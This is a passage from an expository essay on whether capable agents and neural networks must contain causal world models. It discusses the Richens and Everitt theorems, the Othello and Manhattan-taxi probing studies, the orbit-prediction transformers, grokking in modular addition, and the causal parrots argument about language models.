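A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose there are only two variables: X is 1 if a tray of seeds gets water, and Y is 1 if the tray sprouts. The agent sees neither variable. It bets on whether the tray will sprout and receives 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. An analyst wants to know how likely a watered tray is to sprout, but sees only the agent's bets.

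The analyst tells the agent that with probability q somebody will destroy the seeds, which is do(Y=0), and that otherwise somebody will water the tray, which is do(X=1). The agent bets that the tray will sprout when q is 0 and that it won't when q is 1. It switches bets at some value of q in between, where both bets must be equally likely to win. If it switches at q = 0.375, the tray gets water with probability 0.625, so 0.625 × P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5. The probability that a watered tray sprouts is therefore 0.8.

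The analyst repeats this with do(X=0), keeping the tray dry. Suppose the agent now bets against sprouting even when q is 0. Raising the chance that the seeds are destroyed can't change that bet, so the analyst uses do(Y=1), swapping in a tray that has already sprouted. If the bet flips at q = 1/3, then 1/3 + 2/3 × P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5, and the probability that a dry tray sprouts is 0.25. This differs from the 0.8 for a watered tray, so watering causes sprouting.

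Finally, the analyst leaves the watering alone and only threatens to destroy the seeds. A flip at about q = 0.138 means an ordinary tray sprouts with probability 0.58. Given the other two numbers, 60% of ordinary trays must get water, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.58. The analyst now has the whole model. For larger models, the proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the payoff to their causes, and then to the causes of those.

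An agent with the wrong causal model would have bet less well. Suppose it knew how often watering and sprouting go together but believed that gardeners watered trays because they had sprouted. It would then expect a tray to sprout with probability 0.58 whether or not somebody kept it dry. It would bet that trays kept dry would sprout and win 25% of the time, when the opposite bet would have won 75% of the time.

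### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents are rarely perfect. If the seed agent's shortfall can reach 0.05, it may switch bets anywhere between q = 0.344 and q = 0.406, because neither bet is much worse than the other in that range. The analyst's estimate for watered trays could then fall anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. Doubling the permitted shortfall to 0.1 roughly doubles that estimate's range, to between 0.73 and 0.89.

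This imprecision hides weak causes. If watering raised the chance of sprouting by only 0.02, the ranges for watered and dry trays would overlap, and the analyst couldn't tell whether water mattered. The method leaves out any causal link that can't be confirmed, so the recovered graph may lack some arrows but contains no false ones.

Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 random environments with two yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. When they let the agent fall short of the best payoff by up to 30% of the difference in payoff between its two options, the method still found the right direction of causation in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

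The theorems also limit what training can achieve. If a reliable agent's decisions determine the causal model, a training method can guarantee reliability only if its data and assumptions together determine that model too. The two-column weather log fits several causal models, so no method using that log alone could guarantee a forecaster that stays reliable when people push needles.

### Many goals in one world

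In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could act intelligently just by responding to what it senses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues against this for agents that can pursue many goals. Here the rules of the world stay the same while the goals vary, and the agent's actions affect its surroundings, which the earlier result excludes. The result assumes that the world has finitely many states, and that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

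A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent has to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An analyst can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

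A robot faces a door that opens 80% of the time when pushed. Its goal is to push the door 100 times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these options. If the robot is a perfect agent, it chooses "more than r" for every r up to 79 and "at most r" from 80 onwards, so the point where it switches reveals the 80%.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For P = 0.8 and goals of depth 101, this limit is about 0.057 if the agent is perfect and 0.08 if it succeeds half as often as it could. At depth 10,001, the limit for the second agent falls to 0.008, so even an agent that often fails needs an accurate model for long goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the limit for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times P.

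An agent that looks only one step ahead does not need a causal model. It only needs to know which action is better. If pushing opens a door 80% of the time and knocking opens it 30% of the time, the agent should push. It should also push if the figures are 8% and 3%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on any individual probability.

The seed agent also looked only one step ahead, yet the analyst could work out exact probabilities from its bets. This was possible because the agent had to bet well when somebody mixed in events with known odds, and the analyst could measure the unknown probability against those. The choice between pushing and knocking compares two unknown probabilities, with no known odds to measure either against.

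Pursuing new goals also takes less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. For example, a captain may have only two options, to sail or to stay in port. To plan perfectly, she needs to know how likely each combination of air pressure and barometer reading is after each choice, but not whether the pressure moves the needle or the reverse. The direction of causation starts to matter when someone else moves the needle by hand.

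The team tested the method on imperfect agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and that it sees the full state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. It shows that an agent can't use randomness to avoid learning about its world if it succeeds more than half as often as the best agent, although its choices reveal the probabilities less precisely.

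*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the performance requirement. The agent only has to do well on average over a set of tests, and it may choose at random. When it can't see everything, doing well requires memory. Suppose the barometer needle reads low on Monday because it fell by itself, and low on Tuesday because somebody pushed it down from a high reading. The chance of a storm is 0.82 on Monday and 0.18 on Tuesday. An agent that remembers only the current reading has to bet the same way on both days. If such days are equally common, it wins half of its bets, whereas an agent that remembers the push can win 82% of them.

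Nayebi proves more generally that an agent with a small enough average shortfall must distinguish any two histories that call for opposite, confident bets, provided such pairs come up often enough in the tests. Bets at even odds don't reveal the exact probabilities, since an agent will bet on a storm whether its chance is 0.6 or 0.9. To find the probability, the analyst offers the agent a choice between betting on the storm and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. The probability q served the same purpose for the seeds.

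### Recovering a model and using one

In all these proofs, an outside analyst works out the model from the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt call the agent's decision rule "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that each can be worked out from the other. This doesn't imply that the agent represents the model or can use it in that form.

Suppose the seed agent just stores a list of switching points: 0.375 when the alternative to destroying the seeds is watering the tray, 0.138 when it is leaving the tray alone, and so on. The agent looks up the right entry, compares it with q and bets. It bets perfectly on every mixture in the list. The analyst can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to find that watered trays sprout 80% of the time, but nothing in the agent does that division or represents its result. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows that a model is encoded in the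 agent's choices, but not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

The seed analyst supplies the payoff and the names of the variables but learns the 0.8 from the agent. That number is true of real trays, so the agent must contain the information in some form, and the analyst is not merely reading the model into the agent's behaviour. That complaint fits some older results better. Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices are consistent enough can be described as pursuing some payoff in the light of some beliefs. The beliefs need not be true, and Richens and colleagues note that such a description may fit even an agent that acts at random.

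The analyst can also miss a model that the agent uses. An agent that has learned how its world works but plans badly will make poor choices, and the analyst may recover little of the model from them. Researchers who examined the agent's internal states might find more.

Changing the payoff is one way to tell the list from an agent that uses a causal model. If a ticket costs 0.7 and pays 1 when the tray sprouts, a seed agent with the model would buy it for a watered tray, which sprouts with probability 0.8, and refuse it for a dry one. The list contains enough information to work out these choices, but its switching points apply only to bets at even odds. Somebody could add entries for tickets at this price, and then for every other new payoff. Choosing well for a payoff the agent has never encountered is better evidence that it uses a causal model than another thousand good bets at even odds.

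Richens and Everitt write that there is no robust control without "understanding", which they define as learning a causal model of the system. The theorem supports this claim only under that definition. They also propose extracting models from capable systems so that people can understand what those systems do. One of their examples is AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes accurately but has not improved scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. If someone extracted a model from such a program, whoever studied the model would gain the understanding, like the farmer who learns meteorology from her simulator.

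### What the agent has to be told

Richens and Everitt prove their theorems for an agent that knows which change has occurred. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because coping with a known change is easier than coping with an unknown one. Anything an agent must learn for the easier task is also necessary for the harder one.

That argument is correct about what an agent must have learned. But people also expect someone who understands a domain to notice when something has changed, which the agent in the theorem never has to do. For example, a forecaster who sees the barometer needle drop on a calm, bright day might suspect that somebody has touched it.

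### Changes that never come up

The range of changes is the most demanding condition. The agent has to decide well after any change to any variable in the environment, including variables it cannot see. No weather service, for example, has shown that its forecasts would stay accurate under every possible interference with the atmosphere. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. They also leave out some kinds of change, such as adding new variables or selecting cases so that some kinds never reach the agent.

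The 2025 theorem does not require new environments, but it makes strong assumptions about the world. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes worlds where a robot can permanently break something. Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states if its goals never test the difference. If nobody pushes the needle during the tests, an agent can score perfectly without treating a pushed needle differently from one that fell by itself.

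This partly answers Mitchell and Krakauer's question of whether enough statistical correlations could replace a causal model. In the setting of the first theorem, correlations that supported good decisions under every change would contain a causal model. Correlations that work only under the changes people have tried may contain only part of one, and they can fail under the next change. A system's record is therefore evidence about its causal knowledge only to the extent that it includes changes that would have exposed a wrong model.

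### Single cases stay open

Even a perfect record would not establish everything in a correct causal model. The theorems recover probabilities under interventions, but not the answers to counterfactual questions. For example, a doctor betting on survival faces the same odds with either of the two treatments that no trial can tell apart, whoever gets the treatment. Her best bets therefore can't show which treatment she is dealing with, or whether she has any view about which it is.

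Nayebi proves that this limit is general. Unless the world is free of chance, even knowing the exact probabilities of each action's outcomes usually isn't enough to determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. Reliable behaviour therefore doesn't require a fully correct causal model, if a correct model must also answer counterfactual questions. For example, the theorems don't guarantee that a reliable agent could tell whether a treatment killed a particular patient.

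### If understanding is an ability

A defender of ability accounts can reply that the form of the agent's information doesn't matter, because on these accounts understanding a domain consists in being able to do certain things. An agent that acts well under every change has shown in practice that it can handle Woodward's questions, and requiring an inner model as well would demand more than ability.

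This reply is strongest against the demand for equations inside the agent, since most people who understand gardening couldn't write any down. It is weaker against the example of the list of switching points. An agent that relies on the list fails when offered a ticket at a new price, so it lacks abilities that Hills and Elgin require, even though its bets are perfect. An agent that chose well for any payoff and under any change would come much closer to meeting their requirements, but it might still be unable to explain any of its choices.

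Ability accounts also make the necessity claim easier to defend. If understanding a domain includes being able to decide well under every change to it, then in the environments the theorems cover, an agent that understands the domain must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Having learned the model here means only that an analyst could recover it from the agent's decisions. Someone who thinks understanding requires representing causes as causes will want evidence about the agent's internal representations.

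## What networks trained on simple known worlds have learned

Researchers have trained networks on records from small worlds whose rules are completely known, such as a board game, a street grid or a single planet circling a star, and compared what the networks learned with the rules that produced the records. Nobody can check a network's internal states this way for the weather, because nobody has a complete list of the rules that govern it.

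### A board inside a network

An influential early experiment used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so working out the colour of a square from a list of moves requires following the game through.

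Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 entries, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and nothing in its training mentioned a board, colours or rules. The network still learned to predict legal moves reliably. Beckmann and Queloz recount that it did so even in games that opened with C5, although the team had excluded all such games from the training data. These make up a quarter of all possible games, so memorisation can't explain the result.

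The team then fitted probes to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activity, made many errors. Probes with an extra layer reduced the error rate to 1.7%, but a more complex probe might itself be reconstructing part of the board.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed much of this doubt by changing what the probes classified. They trained linear probes to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the probes classified every square almost perfectly. This way of coding the board suits the task, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

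A network might contain a readable board without using it to predict moves. Both teams tested whether it does by editing the internal activity, for example so that a black disc became white or an earlier disc disappeared. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board and illegal on the real one. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to several other language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and found that the models' internal boards were very similar.

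These results show that the network has parts that mirror the squares of the board and that those parts affect its output. It is less clear whether the network represents what causes what in the game. That depends partly on the training games, in which a computer picked each move at random from the legal ones. This makes the games resemble a randomised trial, so a network that correctly predicts what follows each move will also be right about what would follow if somebody forced a player to make that move. The network's vocabulary has no way to express other interventions, such as lifting a disc off the board, and researchers could only imitate them by editing its activity. There is therefore good evidence for a causal model only of what moves do.

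### Directions for a taxi

Predicting a legal next move can be a very easy test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

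They proposed two stricter tests. The first, compression, checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The second, distinction, checks whether, when two sequences lead to different states, the network finds the continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

In one study, researchers turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of compass directions, each starting with an origin and a destination. The true street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes over maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on random wandering routes. All three did very well by the usual standards. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. The network trained on true shortest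 routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys.

They did much worse on compression, scoring 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 out of 1. The team also drew the street map implied by each network's routes. The maps had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether occasional errors could produce such a map, the team added random errors to correct routes at the wandering network's error rate. The map from those routes stayed close to the real one. Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that the network "just didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan."

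Detours made the network less likely to produce a valid journey. At each step, with some probability, the team replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. The table gives the share of journeys that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
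| 1% | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.74 |

A forced turn is an intervention on the route. Someone who always takes the shortest way never makes a wrong turn, so records of their journeys contain no examples of recovering from one, while random routes contain plenty. The same contrast appeared in Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves, while the network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly. Even if expert records are the best examples of good play, they may be poor material for learning what other choices would lead to.

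### A second look at the map

A network can contain a mostly correct map even when the map drawn from its routes is bad. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found such a map by examining the internal activity of the network trained on random routes. Each intersection had its own pattern of activity, and for 99.6% of intersections these patterns identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. A probe of the activity at one intersection correctly predicted where a given turn would lead in 89% of cases.

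The network also used the map. When the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for an intersection next to the destination, the network usually gave the turn that would have been right from there. A separate pattern encoded the direction of the destination. Removing it left the turns legal but made the network much worse at reaching distant places.

The errors arose because the network has to fit thousands of intersections into a space with far fewer dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become the strongest, and the network may then give a turn that is legal at that intersection but impossible where the taxi is. This happened mostly on journeys unlike those in training. Training routes began about nine moves from their destination, while the journeys used to reconstruct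 the map had a median of 32.

Many such mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the compression test. In every pair, the network had the correct position at the end of both routes. Its failures came later, on the long and unusual journeys that the test required, so the test was measuring something other than confusion about position.

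So this network seems to have learned the streets but to lose track of its position on long journeys. Artificially strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a hard version of the detour test from 63% to 72%, though more than a quarter of those detours still failed. The original diagnosis of a missing map does seem right for the networks trained on shortest routes, in which only 13% and 17% of intersections had patterns that reliably identified them.

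### Orbits without gravity

Kepler's rule that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus predicted positions very accurately but did not help with other problems. According to Newton's law of gravity, two bodies attract each other with a force F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses and much else about moving bodies follow from this law.

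Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. On these they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million adjustable settings. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R-squared above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet would not move.

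Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. For our solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity implied by its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of which made physical sense. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. In another it was proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

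For comparison, the team built a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar cases in its training data, and the search recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples. The search method could therefore find the law when the predictions were good. But the comparison model started with quantities that the transformer had to infer, so its success doesn't show that another model could have done better with positions alone.

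The task may also have been unfair. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a light planet and a heavy one can follow almost the same path around a much heavier star, so the path reveals very little about the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two correct force values from every system in the test, so that only the distance varied. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions should reveal both masses. The implied law was still wrong, with a force that fell off exponentially with distance.

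### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues reasoned that when many rules fit a few examples, a network with a model of its world should settle on rules stated in terms of that world. Their inductive bias probe tests this by giving a network many small new tasks and checking how it extends each one to unseen cases. Unlike the Othello probes, and despite its name, it doesn't read the network's internal activity.

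In one example, a walker starts at the left end of a row of five squares and can step left, step right or stay put. The researchers train a network on lists of steps. They then give each square a random label, 0 or 1, show the network the labels for some lists, and ask it to label others. They repeat this many times with new random labels.

"Right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2. A network that thinks in squares, so to speak, gives these two lists the same label every time. The score for respecting state measures how often a network gives the same label to two lists that end in the same place. "Right, right, right" ends on square 4, whose label should match the label of square 2 only by chance, in half of the tasks. The score for distinguishing state measures how far the network's labels for different squares vary in this way. Written out, with m(x) for the network's label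 for list x:

- Respecting state = the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same state.
- Distinguishing state = 1 minus the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to different states.

Both scores, for respecting state and for distinguishing it, are then rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that tracks only which steps are legal treats the three middle squares as one, because every step is legal there, whereas the walker can't step left from square 1 or right from square 5. This network scores 1 for respecting state. Three of the ten pairs of different squares lie in the middle and always get the same label, and the other seven pairs get different labels half the time. The labels therefore differ in 35% of cases, compared with an ideal of 50%, so the network scores 0.7 for distinguishing state. A network that answered at random would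 score 0 for respecting state and 1 for distinguishing it, so neither score means much without the other.

The team applied the probe to five types of network on Othello, where the state is the whole board. They compared networks trained on 20 million games with untrained ones, which had no experience of Othello before the small tasks. They also had each network learn an ordinary new task, predicting whether black or white had more discs on the board.

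| Type of network | Respecting state: untrained, trained | Distinguishing state: untrained, trained | Accuracy on the disc task: untrained, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23, 0.63 | 0.99, 0.80 | 76%, 79% |
| LSTM | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.61 | 79%, 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.62 | 75%, 96% |
| Mamba | 0.30, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.73 | 82%, 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.69 | 82%, 97% |

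All the trained networks predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time, yet none came close to perfect on both scores. To find out what the networks relied on instead, the researchers fine-tuned one to draw the full board. Two Othello boards can differ in several squares and still allow the same moves, and although the network often got squares wrong, the legal moves on its board frequently matched those on the real one.

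The trained transformer scored 0.46 on distinguishing two different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 when the legal moves differed. All five types of network showed a gap in the same direction. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to keep just enough of the board to list the legal moves, like the network that merges the three middle squares. The networks' original training never rewarded them for keeping more.

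### What a network holds and what it carries over

This conclusion and the earlier Othello results, in which probes read the whole board almost perfectly, can both be right because the two kinds of test measure different things. Reading internal activity shows what information a network holds, while the inductive bias probe shows what it carries over to new tasks. A network could hold the whole board and still rely only on which moves are legal when it learns a new task from a hundred labelled examples.

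The taxi network suggests how this could happen, because it kept separate but similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns. If an Othello network arranges boards in the same way, it will easily extend a label learned for one board to others with the same legal moves, even though a probe fitted to many examples can tell the boards apart. Results with more examples only partly support this explanation. When the researchers gave the trained transformer 500 examples per task instead of 100, its score for distinguishing boards rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but its score for respecting them fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

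The transformer's results in the table are also evidence that the two scores don't measure everything it learned. Training on 20 million games raised its accuracy on the disc task from 75% to 96%, but left one score unchanged and lowered the other. The number of discs of each colour depends on the board, so training must have taught it something relevant about boards that the scores missed. Across all the networks, better scores tended to go with better performance on new tasks, but the correlations ranged from about 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task.

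Vafa and colleagues can fairly reply that the point of having a model is to use it on new problems. Scientists use a theory to draw conclusions from a few measurements, and people adapt pre-trained networks to new tasks hoping to do the same. This fits accounts of understanding that emphasise abilities, on which someone who remembered the whole board but never used that memory to answer new questions would understand the game poorly. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that the network understands poorly in this sense than that it has no model.

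### Getting from Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had failed, and changed its design in three ways.

Liu and colleagues first changed how the network received positions. The original design divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any two words. The network had to learn from data that they were close together, and it did so only roughly. An attempt to recover the coordinates from the network's internal codes for the bins gave an R-squared of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that doesn't represent distance properly can hardly represent a force that depends on distance, so Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous numbers.

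With continuous numbers, small errors grow when a network predicts many steps ahead, because it uses its own predictions as input. The simulated planet soon fell into the sun or flew away. To prevent this, the team added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong input.

The remaining change concerned how much of the past the network could see. Under Newton's law, two successive positions are enough to predict the next one. If the interval Δt is short, the next position is approximately

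2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. The team therefore trained some networks that could see only the last two positions and others that could see up to 100.

In the networks that saw two positions, a linear probe could recover the gravitational force with an R-squared of about 0.999. In those that saw 100, the R-squared was only about 0.9 for force but about 0.998 for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse. These networks had fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve. They predicted distant future positions more accurately than the networks that computed forces, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

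The original failure therefore came at least partly from training and design. A transformer can compute gravitational forces without anyone writing in the law, but it needed help, which the researchers chose knowing what the law looks like. The prediction task did not favour Newton's law, since the ellipse method predicted better. This is a practical case of underdetermination, because both methods fit the orbits and the limit on memory determined which one the network learned.

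An intervention would distinguish the two kinds of network. If a rocket nudged the planet into a new orbit, a network that continued the old ellipse would at first predict the wrong positions, while one that computed the force from the last two positions should soon predict correctly again. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian models will do better in unfamiliar situations.

Their network also learned less than Newton's law. Every simulated planet circled a sun of the same mass, so the force per unit of mass depended on position alone. The network had no opportunity to learn how the force changes with the masses, which the formulas in the original experiment had to include, so it couldn't account for a heavier sun. The team also judged success by reading the network's internal activity and didn't repeat the inductive bias probe, so it remains unknown whether a network of this kind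 would use the force when learning a new task.

### From memorising to a rule

The best evidence that training can produce a compact general rule comes from arithmetic. In an experiment that Beckmann and Queloz describe in detail, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13. They trained it on a portion of the 12,769 possible sums and gave it no method for computing them.

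The network first memorised the sums it had seen. Its accuracy on those approached 100%, while its accuracy on new sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums also rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed change from memorising to a general method grokking.

The team found that the network treated numbers as angles. It placed each number on a circle, with 113 steps to a full turn, and added two numbers by combining their rotations. Sums of 113 or more wrap round the circle, leaving the remainder. The network then scored each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the combined rotation, so the correct answer scored 1.

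A single circle isn't precise enough, because the correct answer scores 1 and an answer off by one scores 0.998. On a circle where each step is 20 times as large, the same wrong answer scores only 0.44. But an answer off by 17 scores 0.998 on this second circle, because 17 of the larger steps come to almost exactly three full turns. On the original circle, that answer scores 0.59. Only the correct answer scores 1 on both circles, so it has the highest total when the scores are added. The network added the scores from five circles.

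The network changed more gradually than its accuracy did. The researchers switched off parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the circles had developed gradually while the network still relied mainly on memorised sums. Accuracy jumped as the network lost those memorised sums. The jump happened consistently only when training penalised large internal settings, because memorising every sum separately incurs a larger penalty than using the circles. As with the orbits, what the network learned depended on a pressure that the designers had added.

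Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to distinguish three kinds of understanding in language models. Conceptual understanding means having an internal pattern that unites the many ways a thing can appear, like Claude 3 Sonnet's pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting such patterns to represent facts and tracking those facts as they change, as the Othello network does with its board. Principled understanding means having a compact mechanism that produces a whole class of facts, as the addition network does.

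This scheme measures how far a network unifies its information, not whether it represents causes. Arithmetic has no causes, and an orbit network that fits ellipses would seem to qualify for principled understanding too, since one compact method covers every orbit. The scheme suits philosophers who think of understanding as seeing connections. Even its highest tier is not enough for those who think that understanding the planets requires knowing what moves them.

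### Rules and shortcuts in one network

A network that has learned a general rule doesn't necessarily stop using cruder methods. Beckmann and Queloz call the usual result a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which work in parallel and jointly determine the output. The Othello network, for example, has an internal board, but it also has narrow rules that update particular squares when someone plays A4 with certain neighbouring squares occupied. Other units track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage. Near the end of a game, the network seems to rely less on its internal board, perhaps because simpler methods are good enough when few squares are left.

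Addition in a large language model works in a similar way. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that estimates the answer at roughly 92, another that determines that it ends in 95, and a third that determines that the last digit is 5. Each is a partial rule, and together they give the right answer, 95, because their results agree.

A network can learn a correct rule alongside other mechanisms that interfere with it. In one study of how language models judge simple logical arguments, researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows an argument's form regardless of its subject. Other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible, and they can override it. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one of the same form about apples being fruit. Finding the right rule inside a network shows that training produced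 it, but researchers still have to check case by case whether the rule determines the answer.

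## Whether language models understand what they say about a domain

A language model learns from what people choose to write about, whereas a weather station's log records every reading. People mention a falling barometer more often before a hurricane than before a dull afternoon, so a low reading is probably followed by a storm more often in text than in the world. A language model is therefore first a model of what people write, and it can be a model of storms or medicines only to the extent that the writing depends on them.

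In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) asked several early language models whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier. GPT-3, released in 2020, chose the metal. When the team supplied this wrong answer and added that it "is what most people say, but in reality", GPT-3 correctly continued that the two weigh the same. The added words contain no physics, but they are typical of text that corrects a common mistake. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered correctly without the hint.

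Freeborn therefore separates the question of whether language models understand human language from the question of whether that gives them an understanding of the world. Each question needs its own evidence. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, draws a related distinction between inferential semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to each other, and referential semantics, which concerns how words relate to things. Inferential semantics includes knowing that "the barometer fell" makes "a storm is coming" more likely.

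Søgaard argues that language models have both kinds. Part of his evidence is that researchers can build a bilingual dictionary without translated examples by lining up the internal word patterns of models for two languages. This works because the patterns have similar arrangements in both languages, which he thinks would not happen if the models had learned only how words relate to other words. He also thinks that words can refer to things through chains of communication, as a name does when people pass it on. Some philosophers hold that only chatbots fine-tuned on human feedback can refer to things. Søgaard objects that fine-tuning might leave an already optimal model unchanged, in which case their view would imply that only the fine-tuned one of two identical models can refer to storms.

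Even if "barometer", "pressure" and "storm" refer to the right things, a model may still be wrong about which of them causes which.

### The causal parrots argument

Zečević and colleagues argue that language models only "talk causality". Their reasoning has five steps:

1. A language model learns passively. It predicts text and never intervenes in the domain that the text describes.
2. Passive data do not settle what causes what unless one adds causal assumptions.
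3. So a language model cannot work out causes from patterns in its data alone.
4. Language models nevertheless answer some causal questions correctly.
5. So their correct answers repeat causal statements that occur in the text.

The claim about passive data comes from the causal hierarchy theorem. Taken alone, it might suggest that language models should fail at causal questions however large they become. Zečević and colleagues point to a "loop hole": the data may themselves contain the causal assumptions. For example, one can measure altitude and temperature in many places and try to infer which affects the other, or one can read in an encyclopedia that air gets colder with altitude, which someone else has already worked out.

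To make this precise, they use the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. They assume that national wealth causes both. In a simplified version, three fair coins decide whether a country is rich, whether it would eat a lot of chocolate if rich, and whether it would produce many laureates if rich. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. But making a country eat a lot of chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at a quarter.

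A second model could have only one variable, a drawing of the causes in the first. Zečević and colleagues call this a meta structural causal model. Someone who observes the drawing sees no arrow from chocolate to laureates and can conclude that the chance stays at a quarter. They have answered an interventional question about the first model by observing the second. Text can work in the same way. "Barometers don't cause storms" is a claim about interventions, but a system can learn by observation how often people write it and after which questions.

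They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimised its training error. Proving this would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the text, showing that giving those facts as answers minimises training error, and showing that the models do give them. They consider the first two tasks infeasible or extremely difficult, so their experiments address only the third.

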